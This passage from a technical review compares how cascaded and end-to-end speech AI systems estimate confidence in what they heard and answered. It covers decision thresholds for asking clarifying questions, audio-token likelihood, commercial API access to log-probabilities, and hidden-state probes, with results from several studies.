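Latif and colleagues point out that earlier spoken dialogue systems used the recogniser's confidence to decide whether to carry out a request, check it with the user or reject it. Some systems also kept a probability distribution over what the user might want and chose the action with the highest expected reward. This carried uncertainty about the user's words from one turn to the next. Latif and colleagues argue that current audio agents have largely abandoned this approach.

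They also derive a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that an action is what the user intended, G the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one, and κ the effort that a question costs the user. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)C. Asking has a value of G − κ, if we assume that the reply always settles the matter. Acting is therefore at least as good when:

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

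With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 2 for asking a question, the threshold for playing a song is 0.67 if the penalty for playing the wrong one is 1. The threshold for making a payment is 0.98 if the penalty for a wrong payment is 95. If the probabilities in the parking example belonged to a song request, the system would play the song based on the cascade's 0.95 but ask based on the full value of 0.59. With the overconfident recogniser, it would play the song even after summing over transcripts. The rule compares p with a fixed number, so it needs good calibration, not just a good ranking.

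The p in this rule also covers whether the speech was addressed to the system and whether the speaker had the authority to make the request. If a television character says "order more milk", the system should not order any, even if the transcript is perfect and has a probability of 0.99. In tests on recorded audio, Latif and colleagues reduced the share of side talk that their agent acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10% by adding an explicit decision step. The agent still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, including those that needed a successful clarifying question. The most important evidence was about who was speaking and to whom, which a transcript's token probabilities don't contain.

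The best question to ask the user depends on why the recogniser failed. If a passing lorry drowned out a word, the system should ask the user to repeat it. If the recording is clear but the word is an unfamiliar name, the recogniser will probably fail on it again, so the system should ask for the spelling. A low token probability doesn't distinguish the two cases. Peng and colleagues therefore trained small networks on the hidden states of an existing recogniser. One network detects errors caused by poor sound, another detects errors caused by unfamiliar content or accents, a third detects missing words, and a fourth is trained to identify the kind of distortion.

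They compared the first two networks with a confidence score based on the entropy of the recogniser's token probabilities. For each test set, they chose the entropy threshold that gave about the same rate of false alarms, meaning correct words flagged as errors.

| Test speech | False alarms | Errors found, entropy score | Errors found, trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance calls, original audio | 4.0% | 23.7% | 58.0% |
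| Accented English | 1.1% | 13.3% | 39.4% |
| Finance calls, artificial distortions | 9.7% | 41.6% | 52.3% |
| GigaSpeech (new to the networks) | 5.4% | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| OpenHermes (new) | 2.0% | 75.0% | 43.6% |
| Alpaca (new) | 4.5% | 53.3% | 71.1% |
| Wall Street Journal (new) | 0.7% | 7.4% | 29.7% |

On the finance calls, the entropy score missed about three quarters of the errors even though the audio was clean. The recogniser was often confidently wrong about specialist terms. Peng and colleagues trained their networks on finance calls and accented speech like those in the first three rows, and the networks' advantage shrank on the four unfamiliar collections. There they found an average of 44% of the errors, and the entropy score found 40%. Peng and colleagues call this strong generalisation, although the entropy score did much better on OpenHermes. The advantage of the confidence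 modules in earlier recognition experiments also shrank on new data.

The full system, which asks up to three questions, reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1% on distorted finance calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English. GPT-5.2's grades for answers to distorted spoken instructions from Alpaca rose from 69.1 to 82.5 out of 100, close to the 83.9 for clean recordings.

These results come from simulated users. GPT-5.2 wrote the users' replies, and a speech synthesiser read them in a clean voice that the recogniser could easily transcribe. When the synthesiser imitated the original accented speakers, the word error rate on Indian-accented English fell only to 5.15%, about a third less improvement than with the clean voice. The fourth network was poor at telling noise from echo, but recordings it misdiagnosed still improved about 60% as much as those it diagnosed correctly.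 Errors that no network flagged did more harm, because the system did not ask the user about them.

### What an end-to-end model could learn

A speech LLM computes P(y | a) without a transcript, so its token probability could include the risk of mishearing. For example, suppose the training data contain many recordings as unclear as the driver's, and the speaker said "fifteen" in 60% of them. Suppose also that a text model wrote the target answers after reading the true words. "Yes" is then the target in 59% of these examples, so log loss is lowest when the speech model gives "yes" a probability of 0.59.

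If the training recordings are all clear, the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with unclear ones. Training then leaves its confidence on them unconstrained, like the plant model's confidence under water. Later training that rewards only right answers can also push the probability of "yes" from 0.59 towards 1, as in the example of Paris and Lyon.

Some speech models transcribe the input before they answer. The probability of the answer then depends on the transcript as well as the audio. If the transcript says "fifteen" and the model relies mainly on the transcript, it may give "yes" a probability of 0.95, just as a cascade would.

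A model may also form a transcript internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found words of the transcript in the hidden states of speech LLMs, and some of these models often behaved like a cascade. But an internal transcript can preserve uncertainty about which word was spoken, because a hidden state can represent both "fifteen" and "fifty", while a written transcript has to contain one or the other. The study compared the models' answers and not their confidence, so it doesn't show whether this uncertainty survives.

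Even an ideal end-to-end probability of, say, 0.59 wouldn't show whether the uncertainty was in recognising the speech or in answering the question. A cascade gives a separate score for each step. If the recogniser's score is 0.6 and the answer's is 0.95, the uncertainty is mainly in the recognition, so the user should repeat the question. If the scores are 0.98 and 0.6, the uncertainty is mainly in the answer, and repeating the question wouldn't help.

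### The likelihood of audio tokens

A model that generates speech directly does so by predicting audio tokens. These often come from a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into discrete codes and can turn them back into sound. Many codecs use several codes for each instant. The first gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. Together, the codes determine the words, voice, intonation, timing and any background noise.

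The likelihood of a spoken answer therefore mixes its content with its sound. If s is the sequence of audio tokens and w the words it contains, then:

P(s | a) = P(w | a) × P(s | w, a)

The second factor is tiny because there are so many ways to say the same words. Suppose a model gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05. In one sample it produces "yes" in a lively voice, and that exact sound has a probability of 10^−40 given the word. In another it produces "no" in a flat, predictable voice, and that sound has a probability of 10^−38 given the word. The likelihood of the spoken "yes" is 9.5 × 10^−41 and that of the spoken "no" is 5 × 10^−40, so the recording of "no" is about five times as likely, even though the word itself is much less likely than "yes".

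Length normalisation doesn't solve this. If each recording has 100 audio tokens and only the word probability changes, from 0.95 to 0.05, the geometric mean falls by just 3%. Ordinary variation in the voice could easily hide such a small change.

*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Sju, Tseng et al., 2026) examines a similar problem in models that continue a spoken prompt. Researchers often judge these models by global token perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of all the audio tokens in a recording. The paper uses a test with pairs of recordings, one consistent and one in which the speaker, mood, background or room changes abruptly. A good model should assign a lower probability to the inconsistent recording.

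In the stronger models, the log-probability dropped sharply just after the change and soon recovered. Averaging over the whole recording diluted this drop with variation from the rest of the recording. To correct for this, Sju and colleagues tried counting only the half second after the change. They also tried subtracting the log-probability that the same tokens would have without the prompt, which leaves the part that depends on the prompt.

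People then rated 450 continuations generated by nine models. The correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.64 for global token perplexity, 0.70 for the half-second version and 0.80 for the version that subtracts the log-probability without the prompt.

The second correction could in principle be useful for spoken answers if it compared the log-probability of the answer's audio with and without the question. A flat voice would be easy to predict in both cases, so much of its effect would cancel out. Grace and Wang's comparison with a silent recording works in a similar way, and it penalised right answers that were likely without the audio. The half-second version would be harder to adapt, because nobody knows in advance where an answer goes wrong. Sju and colleagues tested for consistent sound and pleasing continuations, so their results don't show that either score can find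 false statements.

Another idea is to count only the tokens that carry content. Some models have separate tokens for content, but the separation is incomplete. The expressive version of Spirit-LM has speech tokens that its developers describe as semantic, along with tokens for pitch and style. Sju and colleagues measured how much each kind contributed to detecting changes in the sound under global perplexity. The semantic tokens contributed 9.9 percentage points of accuracy and the other two kinds together 9.1, so the probabilities of the semantic tokens evidently depend on the sound as well.

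### Text streams inside speech-to-speech models

Text tokens are a better source of a content score. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker writes the text of the reply, and its token probabilities don't depend on how the voice will sound, so every score for written answers also applies to them.

Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, can listen and speak at the same time. It predicts the text of its speech along with the audio, with one text token for every 80 milliseconds, just before the audio tokens for the same interval. Most words last longer than 80 milliseconds, so many of the text tokens are padding that stands for no new text.

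When a model can output padding instead of a word, the word's probability also depends on timing. Suppose the next word is due soon, and the model gives padding 0.60, "Vienna" 0.36 and "Sydney" 0.04. The probability of "Vienna" is low only because the model splits probability between starting the word now and starting it a moment later. Dividing each word's probability by 0.40, the total for the two words, gives 0.90 for "Vienna" and 0.10 for "Sydney", which is closer to the model's confidence in the content. For the same reason, a content score for the whole reply should leave out the positions where the model output padding.

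The text and audio tokens also need separate scores. According to Sju and colleagues, the usual practice for models with several streams is to merge all the tokens into one sequence and weight them equally. Since there can be many audio tokens for each text token, the merged score would mostly reflect the audio.

Even a good text score covers only the words in the model's text stream. The speech generator might skip or mispronounce a word without changing the text probabilities. A developer could check for this by running a recogniser on the spoken output and comparing its transcript with the text stream.

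### Access to probabilities in commercial voice interfaces

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of these probabilities. The main commercial voice interfaces provide far less.

OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation describes log-probabilities for the transcript of the user's speech, but a separate speech recogniser produces that transcript, while the voice model works from the audio. The documentation warns that the transcript may differ from the voice model's interpretation and recommends treating it as a rough guide. A low log-probability in the transcript may still indicate poor audio, which probably makes the voice model's task harder too. The documented message for the voice model's own reply contains the audio and its transcript but no probabilities.

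OpenAI released its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, to developers on September 10, 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the release of version 1.1 on November 20 (*OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API*, 2026). The transcript messages described in OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* contain pieces of text and their approximate timing for both speakers, but no probabilities.

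Google's *Live API* documentation explicitly lists log-probabilities among the settings that it doesn't support. Its transcripts contain only text and a language code.

| Interface | Probabilities for the user's words | Probabilities for the spoken reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime | on request, from a separate recogniser | none documented |
| OpenAI GPT-Live | none documented | none documented |
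| Google Live API | none documented | not supported |

GPT-Live has a partial way around this, because it can delegate reasoning and tool use to a second model, as OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* explains. Developers can run this second model themselves and choose one that returns token probabilities. If OpenAI runs it, the message format in OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket* reference has a field for log-probabilities, but live sessions may not fill it in. Like a cascade's scores, these show how confident the second model is about the request it received, but not whether the voice model heard the user correctly. The voice model may also paraphrase the result when it speaks.

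Developers who build their own cascade have better access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create transcription* page shows how to request log-probabilities from the speech recogniser gpt-4o-transcribe, although OpenAI plans to shut that model down on February 26, 2027. If the text model also returns probabilities, the developer has them for both the transcript and the text model's output.

These two scores don't determine the full probability unless the recogniser also returns alternative transcripts. In the parking example, a developer might know only that the best transcript has a probability of 0.6 and that "yes" has a probability of 0.95 given that transcript. The remaining transcripts have a total probability of 0.4 and might all lead to "yes" or all to "no", so the full probability of "yes" could be anywhere between 0.57 and 0.97. The range is usually even wider for a long transcript,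 because versions with small differences in wording and punctuation share the probability, and each one gets little of it.

Without token probabilities, a developer can ask a voice model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. GPT-Live makes this fairly easy in testing, because a developer can store a conversation, start several new sessions from the point where it ended, and play the same recording in each. OpenAI suggests this for evaluating voice agents, but a developer could also use the replies to estimate semantic entropy. This method only works with a stored conversation that has already ended, so a developer can't use it to warn a user during the original call.

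## Direct comparisons of cascaded and end-to-end systems

In theory, an end-to-end model's token probability can include the risk of mishearing, which a cascade's answer score leaves out. Few experiments show whether this matters in practice. Only one study, a bachelor's thesis on speech translation, appears to compare token likelihood with output quality in both designs, and it used ordinary recordings of talks. Other comparisons examine which answers the systems give, how much noise harms them, and whether they decline questions that a recording doesn't answer. Those results help predict how confidence would behave but don't measure it.

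### Pairs with the same language model

If a speech LLM and a cascade contain different language models, their answers may differ for reasons unrelated to speech. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa therefore compared each of three open speech LLMs with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and the speech LLM's own underlying language model. The cascade for Ultravox, for example, used Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matching cascade, so Billa compared it with one containing Qwen2.5-7B.

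Three of the tasks depend almost entirely on the words: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, and answering commonsense questions. The audio for these tasks is synthetic speech. The other two tasks, recognising emotion and sarcasm in clips from television shows, also depend on tone of voice.

Billa measured how often two systems gave the same answer with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

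κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems choose the same topic for 95% of stories, and chance agreement is 25%, κ is 0.93.

| Task | κ, Ultravox and its cascade | κ, Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Film reviews | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaved much like its cascade on the word-based tasks, while Qwen2-Audio diverged more. Agreement was higher when the language models matched. On commonsense questions, Ultravox had a κ of 0.78 with the cascade that used the same language model and 0.65 with the Qwen2.5 cascade.

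Low agreement with a cascade doesn't mean a model makes good use of the voice. Qwen2-Audio got only 52.8% of the yes-or-no sarcasm questions right, and all three open speech LLMs recognised emotion less accurately than the Qwen2.5 cascade, which received no information about tone of voice.

### Shared errors

When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. They would agree about 33% of the time by chance, since each story has three wrong topics. In 81% of these joint errors, the transcript was correct. For example, both systems chose "business" for a story about iTunes selling a charity single, but the reference label was "science and technology".

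The recogniser's uncertainty would not help to find errors of this kind, because its transcript was correct. Access to the audio should therefore do little to make an end-to-end model's confidence a better sign of error on such questions. Replacing Whisper large with the much less accurate Whisper small barely changed a cascade's answers to the word-based tasks (κ was between 0.93 and 0.98), so recognition errors seldom affected the answers.

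Because the two designs share errors, disagreement between them is also a weak warning sign. A κ of 0.93 on four topics implies that Ultravox and its cascade disagreed on about 5% of the stories. Ultravox misclassified about 17% of the stories, so checking every disagreement would find at most about a third of its errors.

Two systems can give the same answer with different probabilities. If a cascade gives "business" a probability of 0.95 and a speech LLM gives it 0.55, the two agree perfectly by Billa's measure. Billa did not measure confidence, but Ultravox and its cascade may be overconfident on many of the same stories because they share a language model.

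### Which design copes better with noise

Billa also added babble from several talkers to the synthetic speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, where the speech and the babble have equal power, the Qwen2.5 cascade's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on the word-based tasks. The speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and commonsense questions. On film reviews, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind it.

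Two other studies found the opposite. Both compared Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model, with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and a Qwen2.5 text model of similar size. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* fine-tuned both systems on written instructions for home devices, then tested them on spoken instructions with background babble. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) added noise to synthetic Korean speech asking questions about written passages. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter versions, with Billa's Gemini comparison in the first row.

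| Test and measure | Speech LLM, clean | Speech LLM, 0 dB | Cascade, clean | Cascade, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 90.4% | 80.2% | 88.4% | 85.8% |
| Simple home commands, exact match | 99.3% | 65.8% | 98.3% | 60.2% |
| Varied home requests, right intent | 86.0% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 26.1% |
| Korean questions, F1 (overlap with the right answer) | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.761 |

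Billa did not test Qwen2.5-Omni, so which design works better in noise may depend mostly on how much noisy speech a particular model was trained on. The tasks also differ, since a lost word matters more in a short command than in a film review, which usually contains several clues to its tone.

The Korean comparison, too, reflects ability at the task as well as how well each system handles speech. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.850 on clean recordings, while the cascade's text model scored 0.819 even with the exact written questions, so Qwen2.5-Omni was evidently better at the task itself. However, its score also fell by less in noise, losing 0.036 between clean speech and 0 decibels, compared with 0.052 for the cascade.

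In speech translation, *Hearing to Translate* (2025) found that cascaded systems were the most reliable overall, but that speech LLMs were more resilient to noise and to speakers who switch between languages.

The individual errors suggest which mistakes a cascade's answer score could detect. In the tests of home devices, Whisper turned "heat down" into "feet down", and the text model produced a command to deactivate the feet. A command this odd might well have had a low probability. Whisper also turned a question about rain on Monday into "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the text model treated as a question about transport. Nothing in that sentence would obviously lower the text model's confidence. The speech LLM understood both requests correctly, but on a request for rap music it wrote "rock" as the genre, although Whisper had transcribed "rap" correctly.

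In Korean, where each written character stands for a whole syllable, one wrong character can change the question. In Jung and Choi's example, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". Across 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the 7-billion-parameter text model's F1 was 0.647. They also warned the text models that the question came from a recogniser and might contain errors, which changed F1 by at most 0.006 for the two largest models and lowered it by 0.037 for another, SOLAR. A general warning is a poor substitute for the recogniser's probabilities because it doesn't identify which word is doubtful.

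### The text inside a speech LLM

To find out why some speech LLMs behave like cascades, Billa applied the models' output layers to their intermediate hidden states. In Ultravox, recognisable words emerged in the later layers. By the last layer, 34% of the decoded tokens appeared in the reference transcript. For Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the decoded text was more fragmented.

Billa then gave the decoded text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B to test whether these words were enough to produce Ultravox's answers. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more than the Whisper cascade did (κ of 0.943 against 0.933). A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are often enough to identify a topic. On film reviews, κ was only 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox.

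The hidden states must therefore contain much information that the decoded text leaves out. Some of this information could be uncertainty about the words, because decoding kept only the most likely token at each position. Billa's method could reveal any competing words, but the experiment did not test for them.

Billa also removed information from the hidden states with LEACE, a method that erases the directions a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property. Erasing the directions that predict the first word of the transcript, at nine layers at once, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% on every task in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only 4 percentage points, from 82.9% to 78.9%.

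Billa concludes that the models need their internal text, but the result is hard to interpret. Random guessing would get about half the film reviews right, so an accuracy of 0% suggests that the models had stopped producing usable answers, which is a different failure from losing information about what the speaker said. The erasure also continued while the models generated their answers, so it may have damaged their ability to produce text as well as the information they held about the recording.

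Erasing only the directions that predict which character is being spoken at each moment reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 0% on four of the five tasks, while Ultravox still got 63.8% of the film reviews right. Removing pitch and loudness from Ultravox lowered its accuracy by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, so it seems to make little use of either. If so, its token probabilities probably contain little information about tone of voice, even when the answer depends on tone.

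### Declining to answer on synthetic and human speech

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM, with a cascade of medium-sized Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B on questions that the recording doesn't answer. It used a plain prompt and one that told the model to say so if the audio did not contain the answer.

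The first test used passages read by a synthetic voice, with unanswerable questions written by a language model. The second used human recordings and questions from SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable ones to look answerable. A third test used the same passages and questions with both kinds of voice. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each system answered.

| Questions and voice | Unanswerable questions | Qwen2-Audio, plain prompt | Cascade, plain prompt | Qwen2-Audio, abstention prompt | Cascade, abstention prompt |
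|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, synthetic | 40 | 92.5% | 62.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written, human | 235 | 94.0% | 87.2% | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Paired test, synthetic | 126 | 92.1% | 64.3% | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Paired test, human | 126 | 92.9% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 65.9% |

In the first row, the cascade's large apparent advantage in deciding when to abstain rests on only 40 questions. Under the abstention prompt, the difference is between one wrong answer and seven. Qwen2-Audio also declined 61.7% of the answerable questions in that test, so its low error rate came mainly from declining most questions. It was also at a disadvantage because it processes only the first 30 seconds of a recording, and these passages lasted up to 55 seconds.

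On human recordings, which Nesterenko and colleagues cut to 30 seconds, the two designs were practically equal under the abstention prompt. The cascade declined to answer 11.3% of the answerable questions, while Qwen2-Audio declined 0.7%.

In the paired test, replacing the synthetic voice with a human reader's raised the cascade's rate under the abstention prompt from 11.1% to 65.9%. Qwen2-Audio's rate fell from 78.6% to 72.2%, a change that could be due to chance. The cascade's text model receives only a transcript, so the voice must have affected it through the transcript. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the cascade's increase to recognition errors, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey".

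It's unclear why recognition errors would make a text model answer more often, since a missing name could equally be a reason to abstain. The model may treat a mismatch between the question and a garbled passage as another transcription error and answer with whatever seems closest, but the study doesn't test this. The two systems also use different language models, so the gap between them in any row may not be due to the difference between cascaded and end-to-end design. The change within the cascade doesn't have this problem because the text model stayed the same, though a better recogniser might have made the change smaller.

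These results are a reason for caution about Billa's word-based tasks and the Korean questions, all of which used synthetic voices. Synthetic speech can also be easier for end-to-end models. In the paired test, Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 87.5% of the answerable questions with the synthetic voice and 79.5% with the human one. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found that models answering in text scored a relative 7.5% higher when a synthetic voice replaced the human users' voices.

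Abstaining is a yes-or-no decision, so the comparison doesn't show how confident either system was. Nesterenko and colleagues measured semantic entropy for Qwen2-Audio, but it predicted which unanswerable questions the model would answer only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.506). A probe of the hidden states did better. On 92% of these questions, all ten samples led to the same verdict. The study made no such measurements for the cascade and did not measure token probability for either system.

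### Trained estimators of translation quality

In speech translation, researchers have compared cascaded and end-to-end systems on quality estimation, which means rating a translation without a reference translation. This task is closer to confidence estimation, but most of the work uses a separate model trained to predict ratings. Such a model can rate any translation, including one by a person, and its accuracy is not direct evidence about the translation model's own token probabilities.

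*SpeechQE* (Han, Duh and Carpuat, 2024) compares an end-to-end estimator of translation quality, which takes the original audio and a written translation, with cascades in which a recogniser transcribes the audio and a text estimator compares the transcript with the translation. The two approaches practically tied on 4,160 translations of conference talks. The end-to-end estimator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.509 with human ratings, and the best cascade's had 0.503. Recognition errors harmed the cascades. One text estimator's correlation fell from 0.580 with correct transcripts to 0.486 with a recogniser's.

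A cascade can miss a translation error when its speech recogniser makes the same mistake as the translation model. In one Spanish example, the speaker said "campeonato" (championship), but the model translated it as "camp". The cascade's recogniser transcribed the word as "campamento" (camp), so the translation seemed to fit the transcript. The cascade rated the translation 0.93 and the end-to-end estimator rated it 0.50, while a metric with access to the reference translation gave 0.61. The translation model and the recogniser were both versions of Whisper, which may be why they made the same mistake.

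Han and colleagues also tested the estimators on recordings from FLEURS, which was not in the end-to-end estimator's training data. They used two automatic metrics in place of human ratings. The table compares the end-to-end estimator with a cascade based on xCOMET. The first metric is also xCOMET, and it favours that cascade.

| Recordings | Metric | End-to-end estimator | xCOMET cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
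| Common Voice (familiar) | xCOMET | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| FLEURS (new) | xCOMET | 0.897 | 0.919 |
| Common Voice (familiar) | MetricX | 0.834 | 0.782 |
| FLEURS (new) | MetricX | 0.858 | 0.824 |

By both metrics, the end-to-end estimator did less well relative to the cascade on the new recordings. Han and colleagues suggest that the recogniser had learned from a wider range of audio.

*HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) reports a clearer lead for a newer estimator over its predecessors, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.291 with human ratings, compared with 0.227 for SpeechQE. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.291 means that about 65% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The estimator also slightly outperformed a text estimator that had correct transcripts (0.285). The audio may therefore help in judging a translation, but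 this result doesn't show that a translation model's likelihood uses it.

### Token likelihood in both designs

Kraft's thesis, *Unsupervised Quality Estimation in Spoken Language Translation with Glass-Box Features* (2025), does examine likelihood. It adapts measures from *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which found that a text translation model's sequence probability alone was a competitive predictor of human ratings.

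Kraft's systems translated 2,255 segments of TED talks from English into German. The end-to-end system, SeamlessM4T v2, translated directly from the audio. In the two cascades, Whisper transcribed the audio, and either DeltaLM or the text version of SeamlessM4T v2 translated the transcript. Kraft correlated the average log-probability of the translation's tokens with its score on the quality metric COMET.

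| System | Translation log-probability | Token entropy (strength of correlation) | Recogniser's and translator's log-probabilities added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T from audio | 0.656 | 0.603 | not applicable |
| Whisper, then SeamlessM4T | 0.376 | 0.306 | 0.560 |
| Whisper, then DeltaLM | 0.283 | 0.181 | 0.169 |

The end-to-end model's likelihood was much more closely related to quality than the cascades' translation scores were. This would be expected if those scores leave out uncertainty about which words were spoken, since COMET uses the correct transcript and recognition errors that carry over into the translation lower its score.

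But the difference could also come from how much the translations vary in quality. A correlation tends to be higher when quality varies widely, and the 2020 study found much lower correlations for language pairs whose translations were almost all good. Kraft notes that DeltaLM produced fewer very poor translations than SeamlessM4T. If the end-to-end system's translations varied most in quality, that would tend to raise its correlation. Kraft also obtained DeltaLM's probabilities with different software.

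If the correlation is weak because the translator's score leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty, adding the recogniser's score should help. Adding the two average log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the geometric means of the two sets of token probabilities, which only roughly approximates summing over possible transcripts. With SeamlessM4T as the translator, the correlation rose from 0.376 to 0.560. However, Kraft measured the combined score against a different target, COMET multiplied by a score for transcript accuracy. Whisper's log-probability had a correlation of −0.605 with the word error rate, so some of the improvement came from changing the target. With DeltaLM as the translator, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.169.

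The thesis is therefore suggestive evidence that an end-to-end model's likelihood can reflect more of the total risk of error. It covers only one language pair and one end-to-end model, and its correlations don't measure calibration. TED talks are also clear, rehearsed speech, which is probably common in these models' training data.

### Unfamiliar audio and spoken output

No published study appears to have measured how well token probability predicts correctness in both cascaded and end-to-end systems on the same unfamiliar or degraded audio, whether the systems answer in text or speech.

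There is some evidence from transcription for speech LLMs alone. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) used perplexity to find badly wrong transcripts, which it labelled automatically from errors in wording and meaning. For Qwen2-Audio, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.49 on recordings of the European Parliament, where chance was about 0.03, and 0.69 on noisier telephone calls, where chance was about 0.21 because bad transcripts were much more common. Perplexity covered about 47% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the speeches and 61% on the calls, so it seems to have ranked the call transcripts at least as well. This fits Li and colleagues' word-level results on telephone calls. These results don't show which design is better, since the models, recordings and definitions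 of an error all differ.

There is even less evidence for systems that produce speech. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compares two cascades with two end-to-end systems and finds that the end-to-end systems sound more natural when translating from English, but it doesn't measure the likelihood the systems assigned to their output. *MTP-S2UT* (2025) examines the entropy of speech tokens in direct speech-to-speech translation and finds that training the model to predict several tokens at once lowered the entropy and improved the translations. However, this drop in average entropy doesn't show that the model's wrong translations had higher entropy than its right ones.

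The text version of the missing test would be fairly easy to run with Billa's open models. An experimenter could play the same human recordings to Ultravox and its matched cascade at several noise levels, and calculate the AUROC of the answer's token probability at each level. The cascade would need two scores, one from the text model alone and one that averages its answers over several possible transcripts. If the second score's AUROC matched Ultravox's while the first's fell below it as the noise increased, the likely reason would be that the first score leaves out uncertainty about what was said.

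## What hidden states show that output probabilities do not

A language model computes a hidden state, often a list of several thousand numbers, at every layer and position. A token's probability is a single number computed from the last layer's state. Two answers can have the same token probability but very different hidden states, so the states might contain signs of error that the probability does not.

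Researchers look for such signs with probes like the ones on Whisper's decoder, training a small predictor while the model's own weights stay frozen. They run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, and mark each output as right or wrong. In the commonest version they then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the following formula matches the marks as closely as possible:

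P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If h comes from the end of the prompt, the probe makes its prediction before the model has written anything.

The probe learns from labelled errors, which gives it an advantage over token probability but can also be a weakness. It might learn that the model usually gets long questions wrong, which could be true of the training questions but not of others. A fair comparison with token probability therefore has to include data unlike the probe's training examples.

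### Fabrications that a speech model repeats

Qwen2-Audio answered most questions that could not be answered from the recording. Nesterenko and colleagues trained a linear regression probe on the hidden states of the prompt, which contained both the audio and the question, to predict how often the model would answer such a question. For each of 235 unanswerable questions about human recordings, they sampled ten replies and used the share that gave an answer as the target.

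The best version used the last position of the prompt at layer 16. Its AUROC was 0.773, with a 95% interval from 0.671 to 0.863.

Semantic entropy did no better than chance on the same samples (0.506) because responses to the same question rarely varied. The model's ten samples nearly always agreed on whether to answer, and Nesterenko and colleagues report that it fabricated the same answer each time. In one test it named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521. Ten repetitions of that answer would give a semantic entropy of zero, as would ten refusals of another question.

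Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so it is unknown whether token likelihood would have done better. An answer that appears in all ten of ten samples very probably has a total probability above 0.74, so a fabrication repeated that consistently would also look confident by token likelihood. But token likelihood can still separate an answer with probability 0.99 from one with 0.9999, as it did on multiple-choice questions about audio.

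The evidence for the probe is limited. Only 25 of the 235 questions were negative examples, which the model tended to decline, so each accounts for 4% of the AUROC. Nesterenko and colleagues also tried sixteen settings, combining four layers with four ways of reading the prompt, and 0.773 is the best result. The last position gave similar results at two later layers, 0.733 and 0.771. Averaging the states over the audio positions gave between 0.319 and 0.568, which suggests that the useful signal arises when the model combines the question with the recording.

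The way they divided the data mattered a great deal. Several questions share each recording, and when such questions could fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, the AUROC was close to 1.0. Keeping them together brought it down to about chance. (The paper doesn't say which setting this comparison used. The 0.773 also comes from a split that kept them together.)

The usefulness of the prediction is also unclear. A user can find out whether the model will answer by running it, but needs to know whether the recording contains the answer. The probe was trained and tested only on questions whose answers were not in the recording. Nesterenko and colleagues propose using it to decide when to abstain, but Qwen2-Audio also answers nearly all answerable questions, so a system that abstained whenever the probe predicted an answer might decline most of those too.

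### Probes on written answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues compared probes directly with token scores for text. They trained probes on the hidden states of four Mistral and Llama models and found that the probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The table compares these probes with the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens. Each probe's training and test questions came from the same dataset.

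| Questions | Mistral 7B, token score | Mistral 7B, probe | Llama 3 8B, token score | Llama 3 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
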